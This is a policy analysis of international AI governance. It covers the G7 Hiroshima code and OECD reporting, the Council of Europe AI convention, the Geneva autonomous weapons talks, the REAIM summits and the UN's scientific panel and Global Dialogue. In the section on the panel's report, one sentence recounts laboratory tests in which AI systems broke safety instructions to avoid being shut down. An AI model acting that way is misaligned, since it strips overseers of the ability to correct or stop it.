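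The Forum has one documented success with a government on AI, which predates the alliance. Britain's Office for AI developed its *Guidelines for AI procurement* with the Forum's technology centre. The guidelines set out principles for public bodies that buy AI systems, but create no legal duty themselves. A public buyer who follows them may, however, write some of the advice into a contract, which then binds the supplier. This modest route from soft law to hard law relied on a single government department with money to spend.

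### The G7's Hiroshima code

The G7 started from a stronger position, since its members are governments that could each pass laws. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, it set up the Hiroshima AI Process. The main result was a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI systems, which G7 leaders issued on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit opened.

The code lists 11 actions for developers. Developers should test for risks before and after release, publish what their systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, secure their models against theft, and label AI-generated content where technically feasible. Other actions concern research priorities, technical standards and personal data protection. The code is voluntary, and it expressly lets each jurisdiction implement the actions in its own way. Unlike the Seoul commitments, it does not call for companies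 to name a level of risk at which they would stop.

What sets the Hiroshima code apart from most AI pledges is the follow-up. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to find ways of monitoring how organisations apply the code. The OECD tested a questionnaire in the middle of that year and launched it in February 2025 at the Paris summit. According to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, its questions cover seven areas:

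- how the organisation identifies risks
- information security
- transparency
- internal governance
- authentication of AI-generated content
- research on AI safety
- the advancement of human and global interests

Suppose a developer writes that outside experts attack each of its models before release. The OECD publishes the answer in full under the company's name, so a customer or regulator can compare it with a competitor's answer or with the company's own answer a year later. The OECD does not ask to see the test results. On the page listing the reports, it states that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" them, and that recognition under the scheme does not certify compliance with the code.

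The OECD's 2025 study of the first reports found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, according to EACCNY's summary, *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*. Strictly, the study found that organisations described such methods. The companies that chose to answer are also likely to be the ones with the most to show.

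The exercise may still change behaviour inside a company. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, says that participants found internal benefits in the process. This is plausible, because a company has to find out who is responsible for incident reports before it can describe its procedure. A false answer could also have legal consequences, even though the code itself imposes none. American consumer protection law, for example, prohibits deceptive commercial claims, but no regulator appears to have brought such a case over a Hiroshima report.

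### Who has reported, and what happened at Évian

Nineteen organisations had published reports by April 2025, and 25 had by the end of that year. The total was still 25 on 4 May 2026, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page kept by CAIDP, a civil society group that monitors AI policy.

Later that month the OECD released version 2.0 of the questionnaire alongside a G7 ministers' meeting in Paris. According to the OECD (2026), the new version is simpler for small companies, includes questions about AI agents, and separates organisations that build models from those that build applications or only use them. More than 50 organisations pledged to report.

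Another 35 reports had appeared by 19 November 2026, for a total of 60 from about 44 organisations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both rounds, and the Canadian developer Cohere joined in the second. Sixteen of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had reported again, although the OECD encourages annual updates. Fewer than half of the organisations that pledged in May had reported. Amazon and Mistral AI were among those that had not, though Amazon had reported in 2025. Meta, xAI and all the Chinese developers are missing from both rounds.

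Most of the newcomers are smaller firms or users of AI. No French organisation reported in 2025, but ten did in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch. They included RATP, which runs the Paris metro. A host government can evidently recruit participants at home. This widens the scheme, but the code was originally aimed at developers of the most advanced systems, and readers can learn little about the risks of frontier models from a transport operator's report.

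The G7 leaders met at Évian, in France, from 15 to 17 June 2026, less than three weeks after the launch. They adopted nine declarations, and AI executives joined them for a working lunch. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings briefing on that season's meetings, notes that the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima process.

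The leaders did address AI in a declaration on protecting minors online. According to Tanner and colleagues, the commitments include designing services for safety from the start, adapting chatbots to a child's age, and coordinated measures against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The G7 countries also want their separate national rules to converge on a compatible framework. These are still political promises, but most G7 governments already legislate on these matters, so officials can use existing laws to carry them out. Most of these countries have no comparable law on frontier models.

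The Hiroshima process continued even though the leaders did not mention it at Évian. The French presidency had promoted version 2.0, and most of the new reports appeared in October, after the summit. In March a wider group of countries that support the process, the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, had adopted an action plan for 2026 in Tokyo. The G7 had given the work to an organisation with an office and a budget, so it could continue without the leaders' attention. The Seoul ministers' plan for common risk thresholds had no such organisation behind it. The leaders did, however, miss a chance at Évian to ask more of companies, for instance that someone check the reports.

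### How the OECD's wording gets into national law

The OECD also has its own AI rules, the OECD AI Principles, which its members and six other countries adopted in May 2019 and the organisation revised in 2024. Five principles describe trustworthy AI, which should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and the rule of law, be transparent, be secure and safe, and have someone accountable for it. Five further recommendations to governments include investing in research and preparing workers for change. In June 2019 the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed a set of principles drawn from the OECD's.

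Because the principles are only a recommendation, the OECD has to influence governments in other ways. Its best-known method is peer review, in which officials from some states examine another state's laws and practice and publish their findings. Examiners under the OECD's 1997 Anti-Bribery Convention criticised Britain for years over its outdated bribery law, and Parliament passed a new one in 2010. But that convention is a binding treaty, so the examiners were holding Britain to a duty it had already accepted.

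For AI, the OECD uses a much lighter procedure. The 2019 recommendation instructed an OECD committee to monitor how governments carry out the principles and to report within five years. Governments submit details of their AI policies to a public database and discuss them in working groups, and the OECD has examined some countries in more depth, including Germany in 2024. Officials can learn what other countries have tried, and may be embarrassed to explain why their own has done nothing. But the procedure doesn't end in a ruling on whether a country has violated the principles, which are worded so generally that such a ruling would be hard to write.

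The clearest legal influence comes from the OECD's definition of an AI system. The 2019 recommendation defined it as a machine-based system that can, "for a given set of human-defined objectives", make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. The US Congress used the same definition almost word for word in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. In November 2023 the OECD removed the requirement that humans define the objectives and added "content" to the list of outputs, which made the definition fit chatbots and image generators better. The EU's AI Act of 2024 follows the revised version closely, and its preamble states that the definition should align with the work of international organisations. The Council of Europe's AI convention uses nearly the same words.

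When two countries define an AI system the same way, a company can work out once whether its product counts as one, and regulators can compare incidents without first arguing about what to count. But the definition only determines which systems a law covers. The EU wrote the duties in its AI Act itself, and the American statute mainly organises research. The two laws also follow different editions of the OECD text, so even the definition is not fully shared.

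The rest of what is in national AI laws is harder to credit to the OECD. Many of these laws require transparency or accountability, but legislators would probably have thought of both without the OECD's recommendation. The principles do have standing among specialists. *Assessing the State of AI Policy* (2024), a review of AI laws, directives and reports, advises policymakers to focus on the OECD's recommendations and principles in particular. This is evidence that people read the principles, but it doesn't show that the principles changed any law.

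The Global Partnership on AI extends this work to countries outside the OECD. France and Canada proposed it in 2018, and 15 founding members, including the EU, launched it in 2020 to bring governments and experts together on practical projects. In July 2024 it merged with the OECD's AI work to form a partnership of 44 members, including India and Brazil, but it cannot bind them. The partnership now does supporting work for promises that governments made elsewhere. The OECD lists its current programme as wider participation in the Hiroshima reports, a policy toolkit for countries inside and outside the partnership, and a contribution to the Trusted AI Commons from the New Delhi summit.

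### How the three compare

On the three measures of legalisation (obligation, precision and delegation), the differences between these bodies are mostly in the second and third columns.

| | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | What it does well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum: Presidio Recommendations and alliance | None | Low; mostly general advice | None; the Forum convenes and publishes | Brings companies, officials and civil society together early |
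| G7: Hiroshima code and reports | None | Low for the code, higher for the questionnaire | Slight; the OECD collects reports but does not judge them | Creates a public record that outsiders can compare |
| OECD: AI Principles | Political only | Low for the principles, high for the definition | Slight; a committee monitors and reports | Gives legislators wording that they can copy |

The Forum's openness also makes it a weak rule-maker. Companies can join its alliance easily because membership does not restrict what they do, and the alliance has no procedure for telling a member that it has fallen short. The G7 has got further with companies by asking for something narrower, a report. It is easier to check whether a firm has filed a report than whether it has been "responsible", and the gaps in the OECD's list show which firms have not filed one.

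Of the three, only the OECD can bind its members. Its Council adopts decisions by agreement of all members, but a member that abstains does not block the decision and is not bound by it. If the United States abstained instead of voting against, a decision on reporting serious AI incidents, for example, could bind most of the OECD once each of the other members had completed its own constitutional procedures. China and India are not OECD members, so the decision would not bind them.

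## Which AI negotiations have aimed at a treaty?

Two sets of talks have aimed at binding international rules for AI. The Council of Europe finished a convention on AI and human rights in 2024, but it has not entered into force. In Geneva, governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. (The founding agreement of the China-backed World AI Cooperation Organization sets up an institution rather than rules for AI.) Many participants in both talks wanted law, which was not true of the summits. The drafts grew weaker over time, and the changes suggest which duties governments would not accept.

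### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe began work on AI in 2019, when its Committee of Ministers set up a committee to study whether a treaty was feasible. Stoyanova (2025) recounts in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the committee's 2020 study put forward the option of a "framework convention", which lays down broad principles and lets each state decide how to carry them out. The committee gave three reasons for preferring this form: detailed duties might be premature, states would be more willing to bind themselves, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation. Supporters of soft law make much the same points, so the drafters had accepted part of that case before drafting began.

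A new committee started drafting in 2022. According to the Council of Europe, all 46 member states took part, along with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Mexico. China was not among them, and Russia had lost its membership that March. The organisation also says that 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry were actively involved.

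Much of the bargaining took place in a closed drafting group, and Stoyanova cites press reports that the United States had campaigners excluded from it. Critics also blamed American involvement for weaker safeguards. Their claim is hard to confirm because the Council of Europe does not publish states' positions in treaty talks. Thomas Schneider, the Swiss ambassador now helping to prepare the 2027 Geneva summit, chaired the talks. He defended the secrecy, arguing that delegates must be able to take positions without being quoted publicly.

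### How the duty on companies became a choice

The first draft, from June 2022, covered AI systems "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". It also gave individuals specific rights, including the rights to have a human review a decision and to know that they were dealing with an AI system. Stoyanova found that the July 2023 draft dropped the direct rules for companies and most of the individual rights. It kept the right to know, but the next draft removed it. In the final text, each state "shall seek to ensure" that people are told they are dealing with an AI system, "as appropriate for the context".

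The final convention (Council of Europe, 2024) applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, Article 3 requires each state to "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each state must declare which option it has chosen, but can switch later. The explanatory report says the measures can be administrative or voluntary. A state could therefore try to meet this binding duty by encouraging companies to follow a voluntary code.

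Two states that have joined the convention could handle banks' use of AI to screen loan applications in different ways, and both could plausibly claim to comply. One might apply the convention to companies, so its law must give rejected applicants enough information to contest the decision and somewhere to complain. The other might issue guidance to banks and monitor the results.

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, made up of members of national parliaments, had "always considered" that a treaty should cover private actors. Once the governments had settled on the choice, it urged all member states to apply the convention fully to companies when they ratified it, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

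Only three signatories have declared a choice so far. The EU and Norway will apply the convention's obligations to companies, and Ukraine will take other measures. The EU intends to apply them through its AI Act, which it had already passed, so European companies will notice little difference. But if the EU later weakened the act, it could breach its duty to the other parties.

### What the convention leaves out

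The convention does not cover national defence. A state also need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a "blanket exemption". That is a little strong, since states are still expected to respect international law, including human rights law, in those activities. But a state that uses the exemption has no duties for those activities under the convention's own rules on oversight, testing and complaints.

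The treaty also excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Much of the risk assessment that frontier AI companies promised at Seoul takes place before release, so it falls outside the only AI treaty open for signature.

Even within its scope, the convention leaves states a great deal of discretion. Under Article 12, states "shall take, as appropriate, measures to promote the reliability" of AI and people's confidence in its results. "Shall" makes this a legal duty, but the state decides what is appropriate, "measures" can mean almost anything, and "promote" requires an effort rather than a result. Requirements on quality and security are only something the measures "could include". A government could plausibly argue that sending hospitals a leaflet about checking diagnostic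 software was enough to comply.

Other articles are firmer. Each party must give people an effective way to complain, set up independent oversight bodies with adequate powers, and report on its work within two years of joining. The convention allows no reservations except one for federal states. But no outside body can rule that a party has broken the convention. The parties meet to discuss problems and make recommendations, and they settle disputes by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose. By Abbott and colleagues' measures, the convention is high in obligation and low in precision and delegation.

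Stoyanova argues that abstract wording need not mean weak duties. The AI convention requires states to keep AI consistent with human rights law, and the European Court of Human Rights regularly consults other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights. The court could therefore give a vague principle such as "transparency" a definite meaning. This is a real possibility for the 46 member states, but it wouldn't help people in the United States, Japan or Canada, where the court has no jurisdiction.

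### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

By late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Fifteen of the states belong to the Council of Europe, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The other five are the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, during a ministerial session in Moldova (CADE, *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention*).

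The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU's ratification counts towards the five, but the EU is not a member state, so the convention still needs four more, including three from members. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately. Unless that changes, the three will have to come from the 15 members that have signed, all of which are outside the EU. Ratification by Andorra, Liechtenstein, San Marino and Uruguay would be enough. If the last of them ratified on 10 January 2027, the convention would enter into force on 1 May and bind those four states and the EU.

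The slow start does not prove that countries are reluctant, since the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention had the same ratification threshold and took from November 2001 to March 2004 to reach it. Stronger evidence of reluctance is that no country with a leading AI company has ratified. The United States signed under President Biden but has since rejected global governance of AI, so it seems unlikely to ratify.

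### The autonomous weapons talks and the consensus rule

The convention excludes defence, which leaves military AI to other forums. The main one is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons of 1980, which has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia and China. It consists of a general agreement and five protocols on particular kinds of weapons, such as blinding lasers. Supporters of a treaty want to add a protocol on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention.

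The parties decide by consensus. In practice, the chair presents a text and asks whether anyone objects. If even one delegation does, the chair cannot call a vote and can only drop the text, reword it or postpone it to another meeting.

This procedure favours governments that are content with existing law. They can simply wait, because new rules require a decision. Pressure builds on supporters of new rules as a conference nears its end, because they risk leaving without any agreement, perhaps not even permission to keep talking. They can avoid that only by offering concessions to the objectors.

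The consensus rule also gives a state more power than it needs to protect itself. A party to the 1980 convention chooses which protocols to accept, so Russia could let others adopt a protocol on autonomous weapons and never join it. By objecting, Russia stops willing states from adopting one among themselves within the convention. A government might object because a treaty could constrain that government's allies or put political pressure on states that haven't joined.

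An expert group has handled the subject since 2017. Its latest instructions, from 2023, were to formulate "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The last phrase let the group draft without deciding whether it was writing law. Its Dutch chair produced a single draft, the "rolling text", and revised it after each round of comments. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, more than 70 states held that view.

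The group adopted its text on 5 September 2026. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) presented it as an agreed definition of these weapons and a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported the Dutch foreign minister's statement that 128 countries had agreed to it. Because the group works by consensus, this means that no party objected, but not that all 128 actively supported the text. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, considers the text heavily watered down.

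### The Review Conference of November 2026

The next decision fell to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. A group of seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the push for a legally binding protocol. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Løvold, who favours a treaty, has published a detailed account of how the proposed mandate then changed in closed meetings:

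| When | Proposed mandate | What supporters had lost |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | Nothing yet |
| Thursday evening | The same proposal, with its main terms in square brackets beside weaker alternatives | Agreement on the main terms |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law | The emphasis on new rules |
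| Friday night | Negotiate "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | The presumption that the result would be a protocol |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Any mention of binding force |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | The words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" |

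The verb "elaborate" does not rule out a treaty, although the change of verb got most of the attention. The UN's 2024 cybercrime convention was written by a committee that the General Assembly had set up, on Russia's initiative, to elaborate a convention. The change from "protocol" to "instrument" was a bigger loss for the supporters, because an instrument can be a political declaration.

The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to write the text. The parties will then decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). That decision, in 2028, will again require consensus, so any state that blocked a treaty mandate in 2026 can also block a binding protocol.

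JURIST and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) both attribute the result to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The American delegation preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. According to Løvold, both countries weakened the text during the week, but the objections in the final hours came from Russia, whose delegation reportedly had no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind. It is unclear whether the United States would have blocked the decision alone, because under a consensus rule, once one country objects openly, other opponents don't have to.

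Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". This is partly right, because the group previously had to write elements of an instrument and must now write the instrument itself. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted that the conference had not agreed to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Its disappointment seems better founded than Switzerland's satisfaction. Stop Killer Robots (2023), a coalition of campaign groups, reported that the ICRC's president and the UN secretary-general had jointly called for new law in October 2023, and that the secretary-general had asked states to conclude a binding instrument by 2026. Three years after that call, governments had still not agreed to start negotiating one.

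### The votes in New York

The UN General Assembly, by contrast, allows states to vote, and it has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member, votes on the text first.

| Year | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Votes in favour in the full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152 |
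| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164 |

In October 2026 the committee approved another resolution with 163 votes in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The opponents have been few but important. Russia, India, Belarus, Mali and Niger voted against in the 2023 committee vote, and China, Israel and Iran were among those that abstained, according to the United Nations record. The United States joined the opponents in 2025, when the full Assembly adopted the resolution by 164 votes to 6 with 7 abstentions.

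In these votes, governments supported continuing to discuss autonomous weapons, mostly in Geneva, so the totals do not measure support for a treaty. The 2023 resolution asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. The 2024 resolution set up talks in New York, which Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) describes as the first to include all states. In 2025 the Assembly called on the Geneva group to finish its elements "with a view to future negotiations", as Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) summarizes it.

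A better measure is the campaign's own count during the Review Conference, which found 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. That is far fewer than 163, but if all 128 parties voted under the Vienna Convention's default two-thirds rule, 86 votes would be enough to adopt a treaty. The supporters may well have those votes, but the Geneva procedure doesn't allow them to adopt a treaty by vote.

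### What moving the talks would gain and lose

Løvold concludes that states serious about the problem must now address it elsewhere. They could ask the General Assembly to open negotiations under its own voting rules, or willing states could hold their own conference, as they did for the 1997 landmine treaty. Either way, no single government could stop the others from adopting a text. The Assembly would also include the 60 or so UN members that are not parties to the 1980 convention, some of which may face these weapons without being able to build them.

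However, the states with the most advanced weapons would probably stay away. An agreement without the United States and Russia would leave their arsenals unregulated. Some American allies might hesitate to join a treaty that complicated joint operations. Supporters would also lose the only forum that has a specific mandate on these weapons and still includes all the main military powers.

How much this loss matters depends on what the Geneva talks could still achieve. Waiting would make sense if they were likely to produce a binding protocol that included Russia and the United States by 2028, but after November that seems unlikely. Even if the talks did produce a protocol, neither country would have to join it. A treaty among willing states would at least bind its members and set a standard for judging other states. But it would take time to organise, and the new two-year mandate gives cautious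 governments a reason to put off the decision until 2028.

### The REAIM summits

Some governments have sought non-binding agreements on military AI. The Netherlands and South Korea launched the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. The summits cover far more than autonomous weapons, including software that analyses intelligence or recommends targets to a commander. The host circulates a text and each state decides whether to endorse it, so a state that objects cannot prevent others from endorsing it.

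| Summit | Text | Endorsing states at the summit | US | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 | Yes | No | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | A set of 20 principles | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No | No |

The Call to Action was mostly an invitation to discuss responsible use. Endorsers of the Blueprint went further by agreeing that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In A Coruña, the states affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing. They would share information about their national oversight only when consistent with national security. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine endorsed these principles.

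None of these texts created a legal duty, yet China stopped endorsing them in Seoul and the United States did so in A Coruña. This may be partly because the texts became more specific. The change of government in Washington probably mattered too, since the Trump administration has been wary of international AI texts in general.

### Breadth, duty and scope

In these talks, governments seem to have had to trade off how many states take part, how strong the obligations are, and how much of AI they cover.

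| | Participation | Duty | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | 20 states and the EU have signed; only the EU has ratified | Legal once in force, with wide discretion | Government use of AI; company use in a form each state chooses; no defence |
| Geneva weapons talks | 128 parties, including the US, Russia and China | None yet; legal status undecided | Autonomous weapons only |
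| REAIM summits | About 60 states, falling to 35 | Political | Military AI in general |

The Council of Europe got a binding text, and the American signature on it, by limiting its scope. The text leaves out defence, makes coverage of national security optional and lets each state decide how far to regulate companies. The parties in Geneva kept the scope narrow and the membership broad, but could not agree on what states would be obliged to do. Supporters of a treaty could get stronger obligations among fewer states, but only by abandoning the consensus rule.

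Weaker duties tend to attract more states, but not always. A Coruña drew a smaller group than that tendency would predict. A government may refuse a voluntary text because it dislikes the subject, the host or the idea of shared rules, and softer wording may not persuade it.

When a company trains a frontier model for civilian use, its work before release falls outside the weapons talks and REAIM, and mostly outside the Council of Europe convention. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI covers civilian systems, but it is a forum for discussion. So far, governments have not opened treaty negotiations on the risks from frontier AI that led to the Bletchley summit.

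## What can the United Nations add?

The UN General Assembly could vote to open treaty talks on frontier AI, and no single state could stop it. So far it has taken a more modest step, adopting the Global Digital Compact in September 2024. In this non-binding statement of aims for digital technology, governments agreed to create one body to assess the evidence on AI and another to bring all countries together to discuss its governance. Both produced their first results in July 2026.

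### Two bodies that cannot make rules

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set out the mandates of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Both are limited to civilian AI, which rules out any work on autonomous weapons.

| | Scientific Panel | Global Dialogue |
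|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 experts, in a personal capacity, for three years | Governments "and all relevant stakeholders" |
| Task | Synthesise and analyse existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts | Discuss international cooperation; share best practices and lessons learned |
| Timetable | Reports to the Dialogue every year | Up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York |
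| Output | One "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, with thematic briefs as needed | A summary drafted by two co-chairs |

A co-chairs' summary is two diplomats' account of a meeting. Governments don't negotiate it, so they can't block sentences they dislike, but they also haven't agreed to anything in it. Even the vaguest summit declaration requires more of governments, because each state has to decide whether to endorse it.

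The Assembly set stricter terms for the panel. Candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest, UN employees could not serve, and no more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation. The secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to two, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The members come from 37 countries. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, and Russia, Iran and Israel have one each. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, are the co-chairs.

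### A report without recommendations

The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, five days before the Dialogue met. Its members had about six weeks to write it, and their figures stop in May. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments can either make major decisions about AI now, on thin evidence, or wait for better evidence and perhaps find that it is too late to act.

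The panel found that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. It says there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and it cites laboratory tests in which systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

The panel also counted more than 40 types of governance instrument already in use. They are fragmented, concentrated at the corporate level, and rarely come with any measure of their real-world effect. The panel acknowledges that evidence on whether these instruments work is thin, so neither side of the argument over soft law can point to much data.

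The resolution required the report to be non-prescriptive, and it contains no policy recommendations. The co-chairs defended this restriction when they presented the report, as the transcript of the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General to introduce the preliminary report* shows. A reporter asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine models before release. Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to supply evidence. Ressa argued that leaving them out made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

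The panel separates evidence from advice less cleanly than the co-chairs suggested, because it makes two mild recommendations. It writes that a balanced approach would combine binding laws with voluntary commitments, and it calls a UN platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists.

A larger difficulty is that neither the panel nor the Dialogue has the job of turning the panel's findings into draft rules. Ressa told reporters that the prescribing would happen at the Dialogue, where states are represented, but the Dialogue has no mandate to prescribe anything either.

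### The dispute over independence

Governments disagreed about the panel's independence while negotiating its creation. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in guiding the panel and a larger role in nominating its experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any way for governments to influence it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The panel's independence from big technology companies was much less controversial.

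The first report reopened the question. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, make several complaints:

- The panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions, and it has not published its members' interests.
- It presents a smooth consensus, although its job includes documenting where scientists disagree.
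- It warns that developers assess the safety of their own systems, then relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them.
- It gives frontier AI and catastrophic risk more space than the everyday harms of existing systems, without explaining how it chose.

They stress that none of this is evidence of capture. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that first recommended such a panel, so the criticism comes from a supporter of the idea.

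The Assembly bears much of the responsibility for the panel's dependence on whichever donors come forward, because it told the secretary-general to support the panel from existing resources and encouraged donations. Tucker and colleagues suggest two inexpensive changes: pooling contributions, so that no government's money is tied to a particular piece of work, and creating a standing committee on conflicts of interest.

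Another question is whether governments can filter what the AI panel writes, as they do at the UN's climate panel, where states approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The AI panel states that it had full discretion over its content. If so, it is more independent of governments than the climate panel. It also works far faster, but six weeks leaves little time for outside reviewers to find mistakes.

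The complaint about consensus seems the strongest. Ressa called the report "the minimum we all agree on", and said that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. A government reading the report cannot tell which risks most of the 40 experts take seriously but a few do not, and those may be the risks it most needs advice on.

### Two days in Geneva

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations came from 163 countries, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* adds that there were more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) gives higher figures in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, with more than 170 countries and 4,200 people, perhaps because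 it counted registrations.

*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, had warned against reducing the event to two days of scripted national statements. Such statements filled much of the opening morning, and most national speakers had three minutes before their microphone switched off automatically. The programme also had sessions on AI's opportunities, the AI divide, safety, and human rights.

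The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published their 18-page summary in September. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page from the UN's technology office, lists four areas where they saw views converging:

1. AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so closing them will take sustained investment and cooperation.
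3. Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to look for common ground among existing initiatives.

No government or company has to do anything specific as a result. The list also has no item on the most capable models, although safety was one of the four themes.

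The speeches show more disagreement. The United States, which rejects global governance of AI, sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who talked about adoption, economic growth and deploying AI in ways that preserve liberty. Its presence was low-level, which is a more exact description than the American "absence" that Aneja and Gupta (2026) write of in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. According to Tanner and colleagues, a senior Commission official, speaking for the EU, asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

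China's minister of industry told the opening plenary that the UN is the primary channel for AI governance and that every country has an equal right to develop AI, according to a machine transcript of the session, the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. He promoted Chinese open-source models as a way to lower costs and offered to work on frameworks and standards "based on broad international consensus", but he proposed no binding limit on developers.

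Uruguay spoke for the G77 and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries, and called AI "first and foremost a development issue". The bloc wants permanent support for capacity-building, new voluntary funding, and a Dialogue that leads to practical projects. Kenya's minister warned that countries in the Global South could remain "consumers of technologies that they did not shape" while bearing the risks.

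Some governments called for binding rules. Luxembourg's prime minister, after describing the military uses of AI, said that countries must be ready to set binding international rules where voluntary principles fall short. The prime minister of Eswatini, a small developing country, went further and made one of the clearest calls that morning for binding rules on civilian AI, asking for frameworks that are enforceable both nationally and above the national level, with rules that outsiders can audit and remedies that people can use.

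Speakers also differed over whom governance should protect. Zambia, speaking for a group of states that promotes capacity-building, stressed technological sovereignty and told developers to obey the law of each country where people use their systems. It also urged states not to impose unilateral economic measures contrary to international law, probably meaning trade restrictions such as American export controls on chips. Switzerland, speaking for a coalition of governments that defend freedom online, put human rights law first and warned about arbitrary surveillance. Both could accept a summary that mentions "human rights", but they would find it harder to agree on what a government may do with AI to its own citizens.

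### Why most governments put access first

Six months of consultations before the meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first; most others ranked safety first.

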